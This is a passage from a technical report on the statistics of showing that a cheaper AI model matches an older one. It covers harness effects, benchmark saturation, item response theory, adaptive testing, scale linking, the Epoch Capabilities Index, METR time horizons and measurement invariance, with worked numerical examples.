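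The choice of test conditions matters because later methods can substantially improve an old model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to reach the same score without the new method. Most of the methods they studied had a gain above 5. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, and having a checker choose the best of 100 solutions had a gain above 26 on one mathematics benchmark. They took these numbers from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. They also noted that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, so the same new prompt may not help two models equally.

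More recent results are mixed. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed a harness to shorten old tool results as the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, filled up. With a window of about 20,000 tokens, the model completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. With a wide window, results on the same kind of task changed little. Many early models had short windows, so a modern harness could help them in particular. However, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of one harness with the same model and found no significant improvement, while token use nearly doubled. They used only 50 tasks, too few to rule out a modest gain.

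Test conditions can determine whether a later model appears to match an earlier one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of tasks across different harnesses. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent. The older model is either 19 points behind or slightly ahead, depending on which of its scores is used. Some of the range in those scores may come from the model rather than the harness, since Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the second was better.

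### Mixed conditions in the combined scales

The scale that puts GPT-4o mini level with GPT-4 mixes all three approaches. Ho and colleagues took the scores for five benchmarks from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent set-ups. They took the other scores from outside sources, which generally did not use the same harness for every model. When a model had scores under several settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. The ECI also keeps the highest score across thinking levels and hosting companies, but it scores versions released on different days separately. According to Epoch AI, 14 of the ECI's 59 benchmarks rely on scores that developers reported.

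Keeping the highest score favors models that people have tested in more ways. In the study of identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points, so the best of five such runs would average nearly 2 points above the model's usual score. This error probably favors newer models, which often have several thinking levels to test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini have none, so differences between outside testers' set-ups are probably a bigger problem for that pair.

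### What to record

Testers should keep their records somewhere they control. OpenAI scheduled its own service for storing and running evaluations to close on November 30, 2026. To repeat a comparison years later, other people will need:

- the dated name of each model, the company that hosted it and the dates of the test, plus the weights file and the software that ran it if the weights are public
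- the complete prompts, including system instructions and worked examples
- the temperature, thinking budget and length limits, including any default values
- the version of the harness, the tools it offered and whether it allowed internet access
- every question and every answer, including errors, refusals and unfinished attempts
- the scoring code, the exact version of any grading model or simulated user, and the rule for combining attempts
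- the other set-ups that the testers tried, with their scores

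## Choosing tests that are neither too easy nor too hard

Two models of very different ability can get almost the same score if a test is so easy that both answer nearly every question correctly, or so hard that both fail nearly every one. MMLU, the test of general knowledge, has gone from too hard to too easy. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1.

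The lowest meaningful score, or floor, on four-option questions is 25%, which a model would get by guessing. A model that knew 10% of the answers and guessed the rest would score as well as GPT-2.

The practical ceiling on MMLU is below 100% because some of its questions are faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, such as a wrong official answer, two correct options or missing context. In virology, the figure was 57%. A model that answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score about 93.5%, and it might gain another point or two by happening to match wrong official answers. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and developers have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

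### Why two models at 90% may be far apart

A mathematics test might have 900 school questions and 100 research problems. A model that has only just mastered school mathematics would score 90%, and so would a model that could earn a university mathematics degree but cannot do research, because the test has no questions between the two levels.

Real benchmarks can also give similar scores to models that differ widely in ability. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scores 89% and GPT-4o mini 91%, but Epoch AI rated them 117.0 and 126.1 in an earlier edition of the ECI. That difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the pace before reasoning models, though part of it may be because the Qwen model specializes in programming. The Mock AIME is too hard to separate Llama 3 8B from GPT-4. Both score 1%, but they are nine points apart on the ECI.

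### How much one question reveals

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that place test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The information that the question provides about θ is

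I = a²P(1 − P)

A question gives the most information when P is 50%. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one over the square root of the total information from all the questions. The table assumes that a = 1 and that all questions are equally difficult.

| Success rate | Information per question | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
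| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |

Guessing changes the best level of difficulty. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-parameter model that includes the chance of guessing correctly. Under its formula, a four-option question provides the most information at a success rate of about 68%. At GPT-2's 32.4%, it provides only about 0.02a², roughly as little as a question that can't be guessed provides at 98%.

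Percentage scores hide this loss of information, because they look more precise near the ceiling. If two models each score 98% on 198 separately sampled questions, the 90% interval for the gap is roughly ±2.3 points, so they pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. Two models that each score 40% would fail the same test, because their interval is ±8.1 points. But a fall from 98% to 93% is a loss of 1.31 units of ability in this statistical model, while a fall from 40% to 35% is a loss of only 0.21. The 5-point margin allows about six times as much loss of ability near the ceiling. Testers should set the margin in units of ability or choose a test on which the reference scores near the middle.

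### What logits fix and what they make worse

One way to put scores on an ability scale is to convert each score p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the questions are similar and guessing doesn't affect the scores, equal steps in logits correspond to equal steps in ability. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 logits, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, adds 0.75.

Logits also magnify the effect of label errors (mistakes in the official answers) when a model's score is close to 100%. Suppose a 200-question test has two wrong labels, and a model loses a point on each. Its logit falls by 0.04 if this lowers its score from 50% to 49%, but by 0.70 if the score drops from 99% to 98%.

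The estimated gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 on MMLU depends heavily on how they scored on a few faulty questions. Their overall scores are 0.37 logits apart. If both missed every faulty question, they answered 92.4% and 96.5% of the sound ones correctly, and the true gap is 0.81 logits. If they matched the official answer on a quarter of the faulty questions by luck, the gap is 0.62.

Faulty questions may not affect both models equally. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in law and formal logic. They suggest that these models may have memorized the wrong answers.

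### How fast tests wear out

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of the top five scores on each of 60 text benchmarks with the expected noise. They rated 29 of the benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. The share with those ratings was 43% for benchmarks under two years old and 55% for those over five, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

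The count of 29 depends on how they estimated noise. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. With the ordinary formula, more than four-fifths of the benchmarks moved to a different one of the five saturation categories, although their order changed little. Tests with private questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private.

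FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in 14 months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes it as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro then scored 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7. On the revised set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 remaining private problems, or 97.6%.

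A test that the newest models have saturated can still help check whether a model matches an older one. Tier 4 has the right difficulty for checking whether a cheap model matches GPT-5.4 Pro, but it has too few problems. If two models each scored 38% on the original 48 private problems and their answers were independent, the 90% interval for the gap between their scores would be ±16 points.

Whether a test is saturated can also depend on the set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 62.7% with its standard harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Testers should therefore check how difficult a test is in the harness they plan to use.

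A test can be too easy for a model even if its scale has no maximum score. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

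### One test would suit both models, but the dates do not fit

Testing for a match should be easier than measuring progress in general, because if two models are equal, a test at the right level for one is at the right level for the other. Testers need only enough questions around the reference model's level, rather than questions for every level of ability. If the reference scores 50% and the candidate 98%, the test is too easy to measure the candidate precisely, but the gap is enough to show that the two do not match.

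Choosing a test is harder because the two models are years apart. HumanEval suited GPT-4 well, since at a score of 67% a typical question provides about 0.22a² of information, close to the maximum. But HumanEval dates from 2021, so any later candidate may have trained on its questions. A new private test would avoid this risk, but the reference model may already be retired and unavailable to take it.

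New tests are also usually too hard for an old model, because their designers want to distinguish between the latest models. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, so the test could not show whether a cheap model matches GPT-4. Testers need new questions at the old model's level, written while that model is still on sale. Otherwise, they have to link old and new tests through other models that have been run on both.

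### Cleaning the questions

If the reference model has been retired, testers can still remove faulty questions and regrade its saved answers. They cannot fix a question by rewording it, because the saved answer was to the old wording. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a grading fault in one problem and a wording mistake in another, both found in January 2026. Epoch AI regraded saved answers to the first, but for the second it had to rerun every model that had scored above 10%. With a retired reference model, testers would have to drop the second problem for both models.

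Removing faulty questions from a test raises the highest achievable score but doesn't make the remaining questions harder. GPT-4.1 would score around 95% or 96% on a cleaned MMLU, which is still too high for a precise comparison. Cleaning also shrinks the test. Only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set among the models that Gema and colleagues compared, but tied for first on the sound questions among the ten they re-evaluated. The models in first place, at 93%, answered only one more question correctly than those at 91%.

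### Choosing questions near the reference's level

Testers can also keep only the questions that are moderately hard for the reference, but choosing them using the same answers that will later be scored biases the comparison. Suppose the reference and the candidate each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If testers keep only the questions the reference got wrong, the reference scores zero and the candidate scores about 50%. A less extreme selection causes a smaller bias. Testers can avoid this bias by estimating difficulty from other models of similar ability, or by using one set of the reference's runs to choose the questions and another set to score the reference.

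### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses questions as it goes, giving harder ones after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built one for six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They first used the results of 102 language models to estimate each question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The test then repeatedly estimates the new model's ability from its answers so far and picks the remaining question that is most informative at that level.

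The test of this method, Fluid Benchmarking, used saved versions of six models from different points in pretraining. It measured how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. With 100 adaptively chosen questions per benchmark, the prediction was off by 8.7 places on average, compared with 16.9 for randomly chosen questions. With 50 adaptively chosen questions, it was off by 8.8 places, slightly better than the 9.1 for accuracy on the full benchmarks. The method also reduced fluctuations between successive versions of a model by about two-thirds compared with 100 random questions.

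The method also avoids mislabeled questions, because wrong labels tend to make a question worse at separating strong models from weak ones. Sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 known to be mislabeled when chosen at random and 0.01 when chosen adaptively. The method also delayed saturation. Late in the training of one model, OLMo2-7B, the ability estimate was still rising after accuracy on the commonsense test HellaSwag had leveled off.

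Adaptive testing can only choose from the questions already in the benchmark. If none of the 102 models solved a question, the program cannot estimate how far the question is beyond them, so Hofmann and colleagues advise updating the difficulty estimates regularly. This limit matters less when the goal is to match an older model, whose level is usually well within the range of the models already tested. The experiment used only partly trained open models, so there is less evidence that the method works for finished commercial ones.

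Adaptive tests need few questions to measure a single model. Li and colleagues used only 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 questions to estimate ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. But when two models are compared, they may get different questions, and the comparison then loses much of the precision that comes from pairing their answers.

A fixed set of questions preserves the pairing and can be nearly as efficient as an adaptive test. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compared the two on 287 test runs of a data-analysis agent, using 100 questions to predict the agent's score on a 519-question benchmark. A fixed set spread across levels of difficulty had an average error of 2.65 points, against 2.92 for a simple adaptive test and 2.94 for random questions. A more complex adaptive test, which allowed for several separate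 abilities, reduced the error to 1.97 points, but She and Lin deployed the fixed set because it was simpler to run.

When testers compare a candidate with one named reference model, a fixed set of questions concentrated around the reference's level is usually the better choice. They can score a retired model on this set if they have its answers to the whole benchmark, and they can publish the list of questions before they run the candidate.

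## Putting scores from different tests on one scale

When the reference model has taken only older benchmarks and the candidate only newer ones, their percentages cannot show whether they match. A score of 30% on a hard test may reflect as much ability as 88% on an easy one. Exam boards have the same problem because they write new questions every year, so that students cannot memorize the answers, but universities expect grades to mean the same from year to year. Exam boards solve it by linking, which puts scores from both tests on a common scale.

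### How exam boards link two tests

If the average score rises from 60% to 70% between two years, either the students were better or the test was easier. Exam boards have two ways to find out which. In a common-question design, the two tests share some questions, called anchors. If this year's students also do better on the anchors, they are probably better students. In a common-test-taker design, one group takes both tests, so a difference between its two average scores comes from the tests.

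The second design is awkward with people, who get tired and may learn from the first test. It works better with AI models, which don't tire, and running a model on another benchmark takes only computing time. Most links between AI benchmarks therefore rely on models that have been tested on both.

Both designs often rely on item response theory (IRT). Unlike the two-parameter model described earlier, IRT's one-parameter model assumes that all questions have the same discrimination and differ only in difficulty. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) explains that simple averages treat all questions as interchangeable, whereas IRT can give more credit for hard questions and identify harmful ones, which strong test-takers miss more often than weak ones do. But IRT needs results from many test-takers, while an average needs results from only one.

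IRT estimates have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between the two matters. In the two-parameter model, the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations leaves them unchanged as well. Analysts often set zero at the average ability of the group that took the test. Zero on a scale based on 2026 models then marks a higher ability than zero on a scale based on 2023 models.

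Mean/sigma linking converts one scale to the other by comparing the average and standard deviation (the "sigma") of the anchor questions' difficulties on each scale. The invented example below uses five anchor questions.

| Anchor question | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
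| Average | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The anchors look easier on the new scale because the models that define it are better on average. To convert a new-scale value, multiply it by A and add B:

A = 0.71 / 0.57 = 1.25

B = 0.0 − 1.25 × (−1.2) = 1.5

A candidate with an ability of −0.2 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 1.25 × (−0.2) + 1.5 = 1.25 on the old scale. If the reference's ability is 1.20 on the old scale, the two abilities are very close.

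Real estimates do not line up this neatly, and a single bad anchor can ruin the link. Suppose the answer to question 5 has spread across the web, so its difficulty for the new models drops from −0.4 to −1.4. A becomes 1.77, B becomes 2.47 and the candidate's ability becomes 2.12, nearly a full unit above the reference. The error is this large because question 5 was at the end of the range and strongly affected the standard deviation. If the analyst already knew that the two scales shared a unit, only the zero point would need to shift, and the same bad anchor would move the candidate's ability estimate by just 0.2. Exam boards guard against this problem by using many anchors and dropping any whose difficulty has changed differently from the rest.

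AI leaderboards could use anchors in the same way when they replace their tests. Federiakin analyzed versions 1 and 2 of the Hugging Face leaderboard, a popular ranking of models, in separate studies. If each new version kept some questions from the one before, analysts could put scores from both on a single scale.

### What equating requires

Equating is the strictest form of linking, after which a score on one test can stand in for a score on the other. The psychometricians Paul Holland and Neil Dorans list five conditions for it, and Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan discuss similar ones in their textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*:

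- Same ability: both tests measure the same thing.
- Equal reliability: both tests are equally precise.
- Symmetry: converting a score to the other test and back again returns the original score.
- Equity: it makes no difference to test-takers which test they take.
- Population invariance: the conversion is the same whichever group of test-takers it comes from.

Symmetry depends on how analysts convert the scores, and mean/sigma linking satisfies it. Most pairs of AI benchmarks fail the other four conditions.

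Exam boards build each year's test to the same specification, but the makers of different benchmarks usually set out to test different things. According to Federiakin, few benchmarks have a clear definition of what they measure. Benchmark makers try to cover an ability by asking a very large number of questions, but however many they ask, they can't prove that they have included everything important.

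Benchmarks differ in reliability because they differ so much in size. For a model that scores 40%, the standard error is 0.4 points on MMLU, which has nearly 16,000 questions, and 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198. This also violates the equity condition, because a developer whose model is slightly below a required level would have a better chance of passing on the shorter test, where luck plays a larger part.

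The right conversion between two tests' scores can differ between groups, such as people and models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but score close to chance on questions like those in GPQA. Many models show the opposite pattern. A table built from people's results to convert ARC-AGI scores into GPQA scores would therefore be useless for models, and one built from the results of 2023 models might be wrong for 2026 models.

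Analysts can still link AI benchmarks to estimate whatever general ability the benchmarks share, but linking does not make the scores interchangeable.

### The Rosetta Stone method

Ho and colleagues linked benchmarks by treating each one roughly as IRT treats a single question. Their statistical model is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is steeper when its tasks are about equally hard. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps the result onto an S-curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

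Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or roughly seven benchmarks per model. They left out any model with three or fewer scores because the method depends on models having been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds. As in any two-parameter model, the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 is therefore 1.60 units above WinoGrande's difficulty. The leading models had been gaining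 about 0.55 units a year.

Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimates very little. This is weak evidence that the links are right, because a new anchor mostly just relabels the scale. A more demanding check was to drop some benchmarks at random and refit the model. Over 100 repetitions, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend is therefore fairly stable, but the check does not show how much the gap between two particular models moved. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini are only 0.06 units apart, so they could switch order without visibly affecting the trend.

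The method's prediction errors give a rough idea of how precise each model's capability estimate is. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so predicted scores were typically off by about 10 percentage points. In the middle of a benchmark with a slope of 1, 10 points correspond to 0.4 units of capability. If a model had seven such scores with independent errors, its capability estimate would have a standard error of about 0.15, and the estimated gap between two such models would have a standard error of about 0.21. The leading models took nearly five months to improve by 0.21 units.

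Ho and colleagues' error bars show how far a capability estimate has to move before the fitting error grows by 5%. They don't show how likely the true value is to fall within the bars, so they cannot serve as confidence intervals in an equivalence test.

### How a match depends on the difficulty estimate

Suppose that the reference scores 88% on an old benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and the candidate scores 30% on a new one with a difficulty of 2.8. Both slopes are 1. Solving the formula for capability gives

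C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the score. The reference's capability is 0 + 1.99 = 1.99, and the candidate's is 2.8 − 0.85 = 1.95. The gap is worth less than a month of progress at the leading models' pace, so this looks like a very good match.

But the match depends on the new benchmark's difficulty being 2.8. If it is really 2.5, the candidate has a capability of 1.65 and is about seven months behind. The slope also affects the result. At a difficulty of 2.8, a slope of 2 would put the candidate's capability at 2.38, and a slope of 0.5 would put it at 1.11. The slope would make no difference if the candidate had scored 50%, which is another reason to choose tests near the middle of a model's range.

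Even if the difficulties and slopes were exactly right, the scores would contain sampling noise. With 200 questions in each benchmark, the 90% interval for the gap in capability would be ±0.44, or more than nine months of progress in either direction.

Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the hardest new benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. Few models have done well on these benchmarks, so most scores are on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a score of 2% could come from a hard benchmark or an extremely hard one. If the difficulty estimates are too high, so is the estimated capability of a candidate whose results come mainly from new benchmarks, which makes later models look better than they are. The error should shrink once stronger models score near the middle of the range on these benchmarks, and the candidate's estimated capability would then fall even without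 new tests.

### Averages, double counting and long chains

Ordinary IRT uses the answer to each question, while Ho and colleagues used only each benchmark's average score, because question-level data are often unavailable. As they acknowledge, this makes the result depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it almost twice the weight. Their 38 benchmarks include at least six tests of common sense or elementary science, so skill in those areas counts several times. A score based on thousands of questions also has no more influence on the fit than one based on a few dozen.

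Old and new models often have few benchmarks in common. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a larger set of benchmarks and treats each level of thinking effort as a separate test-taker, but it has scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. Eight of the older question-answering benchmarks have no results for any model released after mid-2024, and scores on most of them had already reached around 90% by then.

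A very old reference and a new candidate may therefore have no benchmarks in common. The reference might share some benchmarks with models from 2024, those models might share others with models from 2025, and the 2025 models might share others with the candidate. Each step adds error. Suppose each step has a standard error of 0.15 units. If the errors are independent, they combine to 0.26 after three steps and 0.30 after four. If they all go in the same direction, as they might if difficulties are overestimated at each step, four errors of 0.15 add up to 0.60, which is more than a year of progress.

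*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* provides some evidence that sparse data can leave comparisons between old and new models uncertain. It estimates four separate abilities for each model. Six of its ten runs settled on one solution and four on another, and the two fit the scores equally well. Compared with the first solution, the second rates nine older models from 2022 and 2023 higher on agentic tasks, which involve long sequences of actions, and nine small models from 2023 and 2024 lower. People compare large older models with small later ones when they claim that a cheap model has caught up, but the data could not determine the gap in agentic ability between them.

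Private versions of a scale have a similar problem. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to build its own scale from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's scale can't be compared with scores on the public scale.

The best remedy is to run the candidate on benchmarks already used to test the reference, even if they are no longer widely used. The two models can then be compared directly, without a chain, although the candidate is more likely to have trained on the questions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini already share several benchmarks, so thin links are less of a concern for them than for a pair further apart.

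### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets its scale

The ECI uses the same formula as the Rosetta Stone method but now fits it differently, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The program draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are consistent with the scores, instead of finding one best value for each. A model's ECI is its average capability over these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

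Each benchmark also has its own noise level, so an erratic one has less influence. To qualify for the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This excludes models tested only on benchmarks that were much too easy or too hard for them.

Epoch AI then rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Because both scores are fixed, neither has an interval, and the interval for any other model shows how uncertain its distance from these two is. If GPT-5 is the reference, the candidate's interval also gives the uncertainty in the gap between the two models.

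For any other pair, analysts should subtract one capability from the other within each draw. The share of draws in which the difference is inside the margin is the estimated probability of a match. Two published intervals are not enough for this calculation, because the two models' errors may be related. For example, an error in the estimated difficulty of a benchmark that both models took may partly cancel out in the subtraction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison of models as a benefit of the new method.

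The same margin in percentage points also equals a different number of ECI points on different benchmarks. WeirdML (a set of machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Near a score of 50%, a 5-percentage-point margin therefore equals 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML and about 1 on ARC-AGI.

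Old models' scores change when Epoch AI refits the index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the program estimates everything together, so a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. GPT-4o mini went from 126.1 in an earlier edition to 126.90 in the 2026 table, a larger change than the 0.71 points that separate it from GPT-4. In the original study, Ho and colleagues added about 100 scores from before 2023, which moved GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62 and GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.61. The set of benchmarks changes too (Epoch AI's *Overview* listed 41 in June 2026), and Epoch AI may also revisit the two models that fix the scale. Anyone who uses the ECI to show a match should take both scores from the same edition and give its date.

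*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of an ECI unit, like that of an IQ point, comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. The results of Ho and colleagues support this. They replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which stretches the scale differently, and it fit the scores about equally well. This matters more for measuring the speed of progress than for showing a match, because two equal models stay equal when the scale is stretched. But stretching changes how much difference a margin allows at different points on the scale.

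Converting the margin into time does not fully solve the problem, because the pace of progress changes. According to Epoch AI, the leading models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so a 3-point margin now represents less than three months of progress instead of six.

### Human working time as a scale

METR takes the difficulty of its software tasks from people instead of from other models' results. It estimates the chance that a model will complete a task as

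P = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the time a skilled person takes, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Two models could take entirely different tasks and still get comparable horizons, without a chain of other models between them, provided that human time reflects difficulty in the same way for both.

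Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction. GPQA Diamond scores alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both results. The formula for the conversion is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

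in minutes. It gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, 4.7 for GPT-4o mini and about three hours for GPT-5. This agreement suggests that the two scales measure related abilities, but the formula does not equate them. It comes from a regression, which is not symmetric. Predicting capability from the time horizon would give a line about 15% flatter than the one obtained by reversing the formula.

The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's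 horizon is in this flat range, where a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in time horizon. A margin such as "within a factor of two" would therefore be much stricter for GPT-4 than for a model with a horizon of several hours.

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if the times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would make them 28 to 47% longer. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A comparison of two models should be similarly robust if the error affects all tasks equally, because it then changes both horizons by the same factor. But if the times are wrong mainly for long tasks, the error will affect a strong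 model more than a weak one.

Long tasks are the least reliable part of the scale. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses than measurements.

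METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

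Some of the work that matters most for AI research has no answer that a program can check. In one of the new tests that Newsroom America describes, models designed evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. If a later model did better, testers would need the same people to grade both models' designs, or at least to check that the new graders applied the old standard.

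## Checking that the tests measure the same ability in both models

Linking two tests assumes that a given score reflects the same ability in both models. Suppose that a benchmark's questions resemble tasks that developers started using in training in 2025. A model from that year might score 66% where an equally able model from 2023 scores 60%. A 2023 model that also scored 66% would be more able than the 2025 model, despite the equal scores. Measurement invariance rules this out, because it means that models of equal ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to.

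Psychologists developed ways to test for invariance so that they could compare groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers of English. They often assume that

score = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the ability and ε is noise. The loading λ is the number of points the score rises for each unit of ability, and the intercept α is the expected score at an ability of zero. In the example, λ might be 10 for both generations, with an intercept of 20 for older models and 26 for newer ones. At an ability of 4, the older model then scores 60 and the newer one 66. An older model needs an ability of 4.6 to score 66.

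Invariance has three levels, each stricter than the one before. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025), a survey study, describes the standard sequence.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests depend on which abilities | The structure of the abilities, but not their amounts |
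| Metric | Also the loadings | How ability relates to other things, such as training compute |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of ability |

A claim that two models match is about levels of ability, so it needs scalar invariance. In item response theory, this means each question must have the same discrimination and difficulty for both models.

### Checking a single question

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when a question is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. The Mantel–Haenszel method tests for it by sorting test-takers into bands by overall score and comparing the groups within each band. In this invented example, 60 older and 60 newer models answer one question.

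| Overall score | Older: right | Older: wrong | Newer: right | Newer: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| Middle | 10 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| High | 8 | 2 | 27 | 3 |

The newer models get the question right 75% of the time and the older ones 40%, but this is partly because more of the newer models are in the top band. Within the bands, the newer models lead by 20, 20 and 10 points. The method combines the bands into one odds ratio, where n is the number of models in each band:

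odds ratio = Σ(newer right × older wrong / n) / Σ(older right × newer wrong / n)

= (2.40 + 3.50 + 1.35) / (0.90 + 1.50 + 0.60) = 2.4

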